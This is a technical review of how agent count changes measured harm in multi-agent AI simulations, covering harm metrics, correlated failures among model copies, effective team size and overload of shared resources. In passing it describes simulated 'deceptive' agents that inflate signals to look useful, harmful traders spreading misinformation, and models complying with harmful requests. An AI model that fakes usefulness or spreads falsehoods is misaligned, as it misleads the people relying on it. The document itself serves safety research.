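# How the number of interacting AI agents changes measured safety outcomes in multi-agent simulations

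## What is counted, what is measured, and what a scaling law would be

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several AI agents share a setting, such as a market or a common resource, and each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. Researchers use these simulations to study harms that arise between agents, such as the spread of a false rumour, the depletion of a resource or a market crash. Most safety testing covers one AI system at a time, so it would miss these harms.

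Deployed AI systems increasingly operate alongside one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many users whose assistants call the same online service, which slows down for everybody when too many call it at once. The assistants can't negotiate with each other, and they act too fast for users to approve each step. Whether the service stays usable depends on what all the assistants do together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the same point about misinformation, arguing that agents that would not spread a falsehood on their own may still amplify one as a population.

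When safety tests cover groups at all, they usually cover only one group size, according to an article by Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London. The article describes *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2025), which found that copies of one model can settle on opposite conventions depending only on how many of them take part. So the practical question is what we can infer about five hundred agents from a test with five or ten.

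### What an agent can be

An agent, in this literature, is a program that chooses actions, with or without a language model. A scripted agent follows rules that a researcher wrote. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) presents a simulator called SWARM that relies mostly on scripted agents. An "honest" agent in SWARM makes good progress on nearly every task, with a little random variation, while a "deceptive" one makes almost none and inflates the signals that make it look useful. Scripted agents need little computing power (a laptop was enough for the main experiments), but they can respond to a new rule only in ways the researcher programmed.

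Willis and colleagues use a language model only before play begins. The model is instructed to be either selfish or collective, writes a strategy in plain English, and then translates it into Python. The code reacts to the history of the game but can't adapt to situations its conditions don't cover. They collected 9,216 strategies from three models for three games. Play needs no further model calls, so they could run groups of 256.

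Querying a language model at every step is the compute-intensive option. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which a small Llama model plays each worker. The worker reads its income and tax rate and replies with a number of working hours, while a separate planner agent adjusts the taxes. With 100 workers and 3,000 steps, one run has 300,000 worker decisions.

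Some simulations mix these designs, so their total agent counts need careful interpretation. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies societies of up to 2,000 traders, but language models control at most ten of them and the rest follow rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, in societies of up to 1,000 traders, the main result had the same direction. This supports the result but also means that it mostly concerns scripted traders.

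### How many agents

"Number of agents" can mean at least three quantities. The agent count, N, is the number of agents that can affect one another's outcomes within one run, where a run is one complete simulation. The group size, n, is the number of agents in one game, when agents from a larger population play in groups. The third quantity is the number of other agents that an agent actually meets or hears from.

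Willis and colleagues vary the group size n in both of their main experiments, but they vary the population size N in only one. In that experiment, a group of 4, 16, 64 or 256 agents plays a single game, so n and N are equal. In the other, a population of 512 plays in groups of 4 or 64, and the agents copy whoever earns more. Because N stays at 512, a difference between the two versions is an effect of group size. In the convention experiments, n is fixed because agents always meet in pairs, while N ranges from two to a million.

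Contacts are easy to overlook because they often grow along with N. If every agent in a debate reads every other agent's answer, adding one agent also gives everyone more to read. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated the two effects by fixing teams of language models at 10 or 30 agents and varying both the number of peers each agent saw and the number of rounds. On a set of maths problems, agreement (where 1 is full consensus) in teams of 10 rose from about 0.5 to between 0.66 and 0.69 as exposure, the number of peers multiplied by the number of rounds, went from 2 to 12. Teams of 30 with the same exposure agreed slightly less, at 0.59 to 0.63. In this case the increase in agreement came from exposure to peers, but a researcher who raised N with every agent connected would have attributed it to team size.

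Each run counts as one independent observation. Agents within a run influence each other, so a thousand decisions from one run can't be treated as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore resample whole runs when they estimate uncertainty. They have twelve runs per condition, while Aiersilan and Savitt have five.

### The measures and their divisors

The same run can look better or worse as agents join, depending on what the researcher divides by.

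| Measure | Calculation | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | harmful interactions or actions as a share of all of them | interactions or actions |
| Harm per agent | total harm divided by N | agents |
| Total harm | sum of all harm in the run | none |
| Any-harm probability | share of runs with at least one harmful event | runs |
| Total welfare, U | sum of all agents' rewards over all rounds | none |
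| Welfare efficiency | (U − worst possible U) / (best possible U − worst possible U) | the range possible in that game at that size |

Any-harm probability is the coarsest of these measures, because an estimate from five runs can only be a multiple of 20%, however many agents each run contains.

Total welfare grows with the number of agents even when behaviour gets worse. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each player either contributes their stake to a common pot or keeps it, and the game doubles the pot and shares it equally. A player earns 2 per round if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. Over 20 rounds, four players who always contribute earn 160 in total, and 256 players who never contribute earn 5,120. The larger group has 32 times the total welfare, but its welfare efficiency is 0, while the smaller group's is 1.

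Efficiency is the better measure for comparing group sizes, but it isn't perfectly neutral either. In another of their games, the group averts a disaster if at least half the players contribute. The worst possible total comes from falling one contributor short, because those contributions achieve nothing, so the group does somewhat better if nobody contributes. With the published payoffs, universal refusal has an efficiency of 0.14 in a group of 4 and 0.25 in a group of 256. The score rises even though the behaviour is identical, because the reference points change with group size.

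In the body of their paper, Karten and colleagues define social welfare as a weighted sum over workers, but in the appendix on tax theory they define it as an average over agents. The difference doesn't matter while the number of workers stays at 100, as it does throughout the paper, but it would determine the result of a comparison across population sizes.

### Soft labels in SWARM

A harm rate requires someone to say which interactions were harmful, and often nobody can tell for certain. Aiersilan and Savitt therefore give each interaction a probability p of having been beneficial, which they call a soft label. SWARM first combines several signals into a score $\hat{v}$ between −1 and +1: task progress has a weight of 0.4, and rework, the verdicts of automatic checks, and the other party's engagement have 0.2 each. It then converts the score into a probability:

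$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\hat{v}}}$$

Toxicity, SWARM's harm rate, is the mean of 1 − p over the interactions the agents accepted. An interaction with p = 0.6 adds 0.4 to the sum, whereas under a yes-or-no label it would count as safe and add nothing. Expected surplus is $p s^+ - (1-p)s^-$, where $s^+$ is the gain from a good interaction and $s^-$ is the loss from a bad one. Expected harm to everybody else is $(1-p)h$, where h is the damage a bad interaction does. In the baseline scenario $s^+$ is 2, $s^-$ is 1 and h is 2, so an interaction with a score of 0.5 has p = 0.73, an expected surplus of 1.19 and an expected harm of 0.54.

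A toxicity of 0.30 is useful for comparing runs of the same simulator, but it doesn't establish that 30% of interactions did harm. Since the score can't exceed 1, p can't exceed 0.88, and even a population with a perfect record would have a toxicity of 0.12. p also can't fall below 0.12 under the published formula, yet the appendix lists an average of 0.098 for adversarial agents, so some setting behind that figure must differ from the formula. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the conversion from score to probability still needs calibration against human judgements.

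The restriction to accepted interactions has a consequence too. In one adversarial scenario all activity stopped after an early phase of exploitation, and toxicity still came out at 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300, because interactions that never happen don't enter the mean. (SWARM's scenarios range from 5 to 10 agents, but the mix of agents and the rules change as well, so they don't form a series in N.)

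An invented example with SWARM's quantities shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose every interaction has p = 0.7 and h = 2, so its expected harm is 0.6. Each pair of five agents interacts once. Then the population grows to fifty, and either each agent still starts two interactions or each pair still interacts once.

| Population | Interactions | Harm rate | Harm per agent | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
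| 5 agents | 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 50 agents, each starts two interactions | 100 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 60 |
| 50 agents, every pair meets once | 1,225 | 0.3 | 14.7 | 735 |

The agents behave identically in all three rows. Population size makes no difference to the harm rate, but a tenfold larger population produces 10 or 120 times as much total harm. The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from how many meetings the designer allowed.

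### What would make it a law

A scaling law is a formula that gives an outcome as a function of agent count. It has a stated shape and a few constants fitted to data, and it must predict the outcome at agent counts not used in the fit. Prediction is a harder test than fitting, because a flexible enough curve will pass near almost any set of points.

Bertalanič and Fortuna provide a clear example, though their subject is the diversity of answers and not safety. They ask how many of N debating language models contribute independent answers, and call this the effective team size. If the answers of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, a standard result from survey statistics gives

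$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = cN^{-\beta}$$

The second equation is a modelling assumption, and c and $\beta$ are the constants to fit. If $\beta$ is 0, correlation stays the same however large the team gets, and the effective size can never pass 1/c. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. The constants fitted on the maths problems imply that 30 debating agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (c = 0.57, $\beta$ = 0.014), while 30 agents that only reread their own earlier answers are equivalent to nearly 6 (c = 0.34, $\beta$ = 0.252).

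They then fitted the constants on teams of 2, 3 and 5 and tested them by predicting results for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5% and 12% across three families of models, compared with more than 30% for a plain power law and more than 65% for a logistic curve. But a simpler version with constant correlation came within about two percentage points of the full version's error on two of the families, so the second constant matters mainly in conditions where diversity keeps growing.

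A trend is a weaker finding than a scaling law. Willis and colleagues report that selfish strategies take over and welfare ends up low in larger groups, based on imitation experiments at n = 4 and n = 64. These two group sizes give a direction, but many curves fit two points, and those curves lead to different predictions for n = 500.

A threshold marks where an outcome changes in kind. Zhang and colleagues vary the share of harmful traders and count a run as collapsed when harmful messages spread widely and the market also suffers a severe price or liquidity shock. At every society size, few runs collapse when the share is low, and the proportion that collapse then climbs steeply over a narrow range of shares. The threshold is the share at which half the runs collapse. Knowing it for 100 traders does not by itself give its value for 2,000, so they fit a formula in which the threshold falls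 in proportion to $N^{-0.222}$, where N is the number of traders. The threshold is 4.7% of traders at N = 100 and 2.2% at N = 2,000, which is an increase from about 5 harmful traders to 44.

Refitting the formula with each society size left out in turn gave exponents between 0.176 and 0.239. The lowest came from leaving out the largest society, which had 2,000 traders. That fit predicts a threshold of about 2.6% at 2,000 traders, compared with 2.2% in the simulations. This is decent agreement for a doubling in size, but 2.2% was also the highest share tried at that size, which makes the measured value less secure. The formula is a candidate law for one simulated market between 100 and 2,000 traders, and I would be wary of extending it to a million.

 

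Threshold size is the number of agents, N, beyond which the collective outcome changes in kind, for example from uncertain to nearly certain. In the convention experiments, it was as low as two agents for some combinations of model and word pair and around ten thousand for others.

### Speed at 1,000 agents

Claims that a simulation "scales to 1,000 agents" are often about how fast it runs, not how safety outcomes change with the number of agents. Karten and colleagues tested their simulated economy with up to 1,000 workers and reported the following speeds.

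| Workers | Worker actions per second | Simulation steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 5.59 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 5.82 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 19.27 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 24.57 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 53.62 | 0.05 |

The table reports computing throughput but no welfare figures for any size. At the last row's speed, a 3,000-step run with 1,000 workers would take 15 to 17 hours, so measuring welfare at that size looks slow but feasible. Karten and colleagues list as a limitation that their evaluation stops at 100 agents.

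## What agent count does to harm figures when agents do not influence one another

Some harm figures rise with agent count even if no agent reacts to another. A null model is a calculation of what a simulation would record if agents did not react to one another. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether a hundred agents did more harm than ten because they interacted or because there were more of them.

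### Independent agents

Suppose that each of N agents causes harm in a run with probability p, and that knowing how one agent behaved tells you nothing about the others. The expected number of harmful agents is Np, and the expected harm rate stays at p. To get the any-harm probability, start from the opposite case. One agent stays harmless with probability 1 − p, so all N stay harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$, and

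$$P(\text{any harm}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With p = 1%, the figures are as follows.

| N | Expected harmful agents | Expected harm rate | Any-harm probability | Standard deviation of the harm rate between runs | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 9.6% | 3.1 points | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 63% | 1.0 point | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | almost 100% | 0.3 points | 499,500 |

In the any-harm column, the probability is about 10% at 10 agents, passes 50% at 69 and reaches 90% at about 230, although each agent behaves the same way regardless of how many there are. Readers could easily mistake this rise for a threshold.

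If each of $N$ agents independently causes harm with probability $p$, the harm rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. A hundred times as many agents therefore reduces the random variation to a tenth, and researchers need fewer runs to detect a real change. Small simulations produce more extreme results in both directions. With ten agents and $p = 1\%$, about 90% of runs record no harm, and the rest record a harm rate of at least 10%.

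The last column matters when harm arises in meetings between agents. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. If every pair meets once and each meeting independently does harm with probability 1%, the same formula applies with pairs in place of agents. The probability of any harm is then 36% for ten agents, and it passes one half at 13 agents instead of 69. Shared resources need a separate baseline, because agents that pick a time or a server at random will sometimes collide.

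Real agents won't all have the same $p$. With different values, the probability that at least one agent does harm is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, or one minus the product of each agent's chance of staying harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the aggregate risk. It studies many separate queries to one model, but the same formula applies to agents that don't interact. Suppose one agent in a hundred is certain to do harm and the other 99 never do. The average $p$ is still 1%, but the probability of any harm is 100%, compared with 63% if every agent had a $p$ of 1%. A test of ten of these agents chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one.

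Jones and colleagues predict such cases from small tests. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the harmful output, even if it usually refuses. After they transform these probabilities with −log(−log p), the largest values rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they predicted the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This is a scaling law for harm without interaction between agents, and it assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries.

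### Agents that resemble one another

Independence is a poor assumption for copies of one model. Copies have the same weights and often face the same situation, so they can fail together without communicating. If an instruction is ambiguous in some runs and clear in others, every copy is likely to do harm in the ambiguous runs and unlikely to in the clear ones. Each copy still makes its own random choice, but one agent's failure is evidence that the run is ambiguous and that the others will fail too. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this explanation for question answering, where separate samples from one model are correlated because some questions are harder than others.

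The effect on the average follows from a short derivation. Let $X_i$ be 1 if agent i does harm and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the correlation between any two agents. Each $X_i$ has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance rp(1 − p). The variance of the average contains N of the first kind of term and N(N − 1) of the second:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)$$

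A group of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent agents would have variance $p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents, which is the effective team size that Bertalanič and Fortuna use:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

When the correlation between agents' outcomes is r = 0.2, the effective number of independent agents is 3.6 for 10 agents and 4.8 for 100, and it stays below 1/r = 5 however many are added. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the variance of the harm rate levels off at p(1 − p)r, where p is each agent's probability of causing harm. Adding agents to a run therefore cannot replace doing more runs. At p = 1% and r = 0.2, the harm rate among 1,000 agents has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.3 points for independent agents.

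Correlation between agents' failures also makes it less likely that at least one agent in a run fails, and more likely that all of them fail together. In 100 runs of ten agents, each with a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is ten. If those failures are scattered, they affect nine or ten runs. If they all fall in one run, every agent in that run fails and the share of runs with any harm drops to 1%, but the total harm is the same.

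How far the any-harm probability falls depends on more than r. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a simple mixture in which, with probability r, all agents have the same outcome, and otherwise they act independently. The any-harm probability is then

$$rp + (1-r)\bigl(1-(1-p)^N\bigr)$$

and the probability that all N fail is $rp + (1-r)p^N$. An alternative is to let the harm probability vary smoothly between runs, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1). The table compares the any-harm probabilities, with p = 1% throughout.

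| N | Independent agents | r = 0.2, all-or-nothing mixture | r = 0.2, smoothly varying risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 51% | 13% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 80% | 20% |

Two simulations with the same harm rate and the same correlation can have any-harm probabilities of 80% and 20%. You can't put the effective number of agents into the any-harm formula, because it matches only the variance of the average. Doing so for 1,000 agents would give about 5%, which is wrong in both cases. The chance that ten agents all fail is $10^{-20}$ under independence, 0.2% in the mixture and about 0.002% with smoothly varying risk.

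*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows both effects. Nine language models from seven model families each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' error rates were between 28% and 36%. If the errors had been independent, at least one model would have erred on about 971 pairs, and all nine would have erred on almost none (0.04 expected). In fact, at least one model erred on 710 pairs, and all nine erred on 51. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6.

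Items that people find hard explain little of this correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The models seem to share weaknesses that human annotators don't have.

### How alike copies of one model are

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model came online at the same time to write a computer game. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, under any name. Eighteen of them chose "mvp-game-loop", so at least 35% of all pairs of agents picked the same name.

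In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs can't copy each other, so copying doesn't explain why the title recurred across runs. In another example, over half of a group of agents asked to make something impressive built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler. The explanation there is less certain because those agents could communicate.

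These are anecdotes, and Anthropic does not say how often agents made varied choices in comparable situations. It also expects agents in real use to differ more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. But the branch name example shows how eighteen agents could make the same bad choice at once.

Repeated sampling provides better evidence for a harm measure. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models and had another model label each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen took five samples per request at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The five labels were not all the same for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model.

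Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because the models refused most requests. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused in 78.5% of its responses. If those refusals had been spread randomly across requests, all five responses would have been refusals for only about 30% of requests, and the other labels would have added almost no matches. In fact, all five labels matched for 87% of requests. Whether a copy of Gemma does harm evidently depends much more on the request than on chance, which is the condition under which copies fail on the same requests.

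*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) estimates the correlation directly, from 64 attempts at each question. It was 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, and about 0.70 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval and reasoning. At those values, any number of copies would be equivalent to at most 3.3 and 1.4 independent agents, respectively. Both values are for whether answers were correct, and the correlation of harmful actions could be higher or lower.

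Using different models makes errors less correlated, but the sources disagree on how much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher error correlation between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, the difference was small. Correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families.

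### The Ringelmann scaling law

The effective number of agents becomes a scaling law once there is a rule for how correlation changes with N. For Bertalanič and Fortuna, that rule is $r = cN^{-\beta}$. They name the resulting law after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments (published in 1913) showed that people pull less per head in larger groups, and they fit it to the share of agents that count as independent:

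$$R(N) = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{1}{1 + c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}$$

The paper recommends estimating c and $\beta$ for a new model and task by running a pilot with teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents on at least 200 questions. For each question, the researcher collects the team's final answers and computes their Shannon entropy H, which measures in bits how evenly the answers are spread. The effective number of agents is $2^H$. Four agents that split two against two have H = 1 and count as 2, while four identical answers count as 1 and four different answers count as 4. For each team size, the researcher averages the effective numbers over the questions and divides by the number of agents, N, then fits the curve's c and $\beta$ to the three results.

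Bertalanič and Fortuna used 724 hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, 1,017 arithmetic word problems called GSM-Hard, and 198 graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. Most of the results below come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in teams of up to 30. The agents first answered alone and then revised twice. In the debate condition, they saw the other agents' answers before revising. The first-round answers therefore provide a baseline without interaction.

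| Task | c and β before communication | Effective number at N = 30, before communication | Effective number at N = 30, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.93 and 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.86 and 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.43 and 0.249 | 4.7 | 1.8 |

The effective numbers in the table follow from the fitted constants. On the multiple-choice tasks, thirty agents are equivalent to about one, whether they debate or never communicate. Someone who measured only the debating teams might therefore blame debate for redundancy that was already there. On the arithmetic problems, however, communication reduces diversity.

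Bertalanič and Fortuna also write that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction, which is hard to reconcile with their own first-round values of 0.93 and 0.86. As with the ambiguous instructions discussed above, the likely explanation is that samples are independent for any single question but correlated across a set of questions of varying difficulty.

The scoring creates part of the ceiling on the multiple-choice tasks. With four options, $2^H$ can't exceed 4, even if thirty agents guess at random, though the measured values are still far below 4. On the arithmetic problems, wrong answers can be any number and each new one counts as extra diversity, which inflates the figure of about 6 for thirty agents that reread only their own answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna scored answers only as right or wrong, the fitted constants gave about 1.4 for the same agents. Harm labels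 are usually yes-or-no too, so 1.4 is probably the better guide for safety work.

Agents often failed together even when they did not communicate. On GPQA Diamond, thirty agents that reread only their own answers were unanimously wrong on 35% of questions. Thirty agents that each erred independently 70% of the time would all be wrong on about 2 questions in 100,000.

The larger model had less diversity. On the arithmetic problems, thirty copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that reread only their own answers counted as 3.8, compared with 6.1 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Teams that mixed three model families had slightly more diversity after debate than single-model teams (1.34 compared with 1.12 on MMLU-Hard), but the pilot's predictions for mixed teams were poor, with an average error of 27%.

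These experiments measure the diversity and correctness of answers to questions, not harm, and they use teams of no more than 30 agents at one temperature setting. To apply the law to safety, a researcher would have to label each agent's action as harmful or harmless and estimate the correlation between agents from many small runs. The rarer the harm, the more runs this takes. At p = 1%, 200 runs with five agents contain about ten harmful actions, which is too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Even a good estimate would predict only how much the harm rate varies between runs at larger N. It wouldn't show whether agents become more harmful as their number grows, because the formula for the effective number doesn't contain p.

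## Overload when agents compete for a limited resource

When agents share a resource that can't serve all of them at once, they can do harm even though each one behaves reasonably by itself. The classic model is the El Farol bar problem, which in its original version has 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats, where nobody enjoys being when it is crowded. *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2004) turns this version into a mathematical model.

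In simulations with AI agents, the limited resource is a charging station, a wireless channel or a server instead of a bar. In each round, each of N agents either requests one unit of the resource or stays out. The resource can serve C requests per round, and a round counts as an overload if the number of requests, A, exceeds C. Capacity resets every round, so agents can't deplete it as they can a fish stock.

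### The random baseline

Agents that can't communicate can still share the resource by chance. If each one enters with probability p = C/N, expected demand is N × C/N = C. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use this rule as their null model. To find how often it leads to overload, start with one particular set of a agents. The probability that exactly those agents enter is $p^a(1-p)^{N-a}$, and there are $\binom{N}{a}$ such sets, so

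$$P(A > C) = 1 - \sum_{a=0}^{C} \binom{N}{a} p^a (1-p)^{N-a}$$

With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent enters with probability p = 1/2, and all 16 combinations of choices are equally likely. Three or more agents enter in five of them, so the probability of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

If capacity is always half the population, demand is as likely to be above C as below it, so the probability of overload is $(1 - P(A=C))/2$. Mean excess demand relative to C, counting rounds without overload as zero, is $P(A=C)/2$. Demand exactly matches capacity in 37.5% of rounds at N = 4 but in only 8% at N = 100. As exact matches become rarer, the probability of overload rises and mean relative excess falls by the same amount.

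| N | C | Rounds with overload | Mean excess, share of capacity | Mean excess, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 19% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 36% | 14% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 46% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 49% | 1.3% | 6.3 |

The larger system is therefore less safe when measured by how often it overloads, but safer when measured by the excess relative to capacity. Frequency matters more if any excess trips a circuit breaker, and relative excess matters more if a server just rejects the surplus requests.

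Larger populations of independent agents also need proportionally less spare capacity. Mori and Johnson point out that agents can always reduce overload by entering with a probability below C/N, but this wastes capacity. To keep overload to about 10% of rounds, four agents would have to enter with probability 0.32, and expected demand would be only 64% of capacity. A hundred agents could enter with probability 0.44, which would raise expected demand to 88% of capacity.

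### Adding agents without adding capacity

If capacity stays at two while the population grows, the trend is different and depends on whether agents adjust to the larger population or keep entering half the time.

| N | Overload, agents enter with probability 2/N | Mean excess | Overload, agents enter with probability 1/2 | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 19% | 31% | 19% |
| 8 | 32% | 23% | 86% | 102% |
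| 100 | 32% | 27% | almost 100% | 2,400% |

Agents that adjust to the capacity-to-population ratio (C/N) keep the overload frequency almost constant, though each of the 100 agents requests the resource in only 2% of rounds. Agents that don't adjust overload the resource in almost every round, and their mean excess demand is 24 times capacity. To predict overload, we therefore need to know C/N and have some idea of whether agents respond to it, as well as the number of agents.

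### Agents that act in blocs

Random variation averages out in large populations only if agents choose independently, and copies of one model often don't. Suppose agents form blocs whose members always make the same choice, and the blocs choose independently. A bloc of s agents then adds s² times the variance of a single agent's choice to the variance of total demand. For seven agents, these multiples sum to 7 if every agent chooses separately, 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 if they form blocs of three, three and one, and 49 if they form a single bloc. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, uses these sums of squares to explain how group structure affects demand.

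The effect of adding agents also depends on whether they form new blocs or join existing ones. With 100 agents in ten blocs of ten and capacity for half of them, demand fluctuates as it would with ten independent agents, so mean excess demand is 12% of capacity, compared with 4% for 100 independent agents. If the population grows to 1,000 by adding more blocs of ten, the excess falls to 4%, but it stays at 12% if the original ten blocs grow to 100 members each.

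An experiment with simulated commuters fits the pattern of blocs that grow with the population. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*) had copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads. A road used by n of N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so road capacity grows with the population. The trip takes 60 minutes if commuters split evenly. If each flips a fair coin, it averages 60 + 40/N minutes, which is 62.0 for 20 commuters and 60.8 for 50.

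The agents did much worse than coin flips would have when a daily message named the less crowded road and warned that many drivers might switch to it. About 96% of the 50 agents stayed on the other road, and the average journey took 95 minutes, compared with 96 minutes in groups of 20. The delay from this shared reaction barely differed between the two group sizes, whereas the delay from random variation shrinks as the number of agents grows.

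Agents stayed on the crowded road even though switching would have shortened their journeys. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a single agent could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. The wording of the message strongly affected the result. When Ezaki and colleagues removed the warning, groups of 50 agents using the same model averaged 64 minutes. Two other model families also moved towards avoidance when warned, but none of their groups got stuck on one road.

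### A crossover at half capacity

Johnson asks whether more sophisticated agents share a resource better. Seven agents run small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and capacity ranges from 1 to 6. In each round, every model reads the recent attendance figures and produces probabilities for the next one. The simulator adds up the probabilities of attendance at or below C to get $p_{\text{LLM}}$, the model's estimate that there will be room. An agent with disposition $p_i$ then enters with probability

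$$p_{\text{eff}} = p_i\,p_{\text{LLM}} + (1-p_i)(1-p_{\text{LLM}})$$

An agent with a disposition of 1 follows the forecast, and one with a disposition of 0 does the opposite. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, each entering with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to rewards |
| 3 | Different models, with fixed dispositions |
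| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt |
| 5 | Level 4 plus tribes, which agents join or leave according to disposition and shared performance |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically and simulated levels 3 to 5 with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds each. When capacity (C) was below about half the population (N), level 1 had the fewest overloads. When C/N was above about 0.6, levels 4 and 5 had almost none. The crossover was near C/N = 0.5 in populations of 7, 11 and 15. Tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce (by 11.9 percentage points at N = 15 and C/N = 0.40) and increased it when the resource was plentiful (by 8.9 points at N = 15 and C/N = 0.67).

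Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents (C/N) determines whether sophistication helps, and suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware". But the comparison favors the level 1 agents, which are given C/N and enter with that probability, so their average demand is right from the start. The other agents never see the capacity and have to reach the right average demand by reacting to attendance.

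A null model without any intelligence produces a similar crossover. The initial dispositions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average one half. If all the models made the same forecast, the formula above would give an expected demand of N/2 whatever the capacity. Compare seven agents that each flip a fair coin with seven that enter with probability C/N:

| Capacity | Overload, probability C/N | Overload, fair coin |
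|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The lines cross between capacities of 3 and 4, at half the population. They would cross there for any N, because entering with probability C/N is the same as flipping a fair coin when C = N/2. Johnson reports 91.5% overload for level 5 at a capacity of 1, close to the 94% for fair coins. The agents weren't necessarily acting like coins, since the models made different forecasts and dispositions changed over time. But finding the crossover at three population sizes is weaker evidence about intelligence than it first appears. The near-absence of overload at high capacity may also reflect underuse rather than skill, since in level 5 only three or four agents typically entered even when there was room for more.

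The coin comparison can't explain why tribes made a difference. Johnson argues that agents usually split into two tribes of three with one agent left over, which limits the variance of demand. But lower variance prevents overloads only if average demand is at or below capacity. With an average demand of 3.5 and a capacity of 2, steadier demand would mean more overloads, so Johnson's argument doesn't by itself explain the benefit under scarcity. Johnson also added the tribes to the simulation by programming rules for loyalty and defection, and leaves open whether agents would form them unprompted.

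### Larger models and more requests

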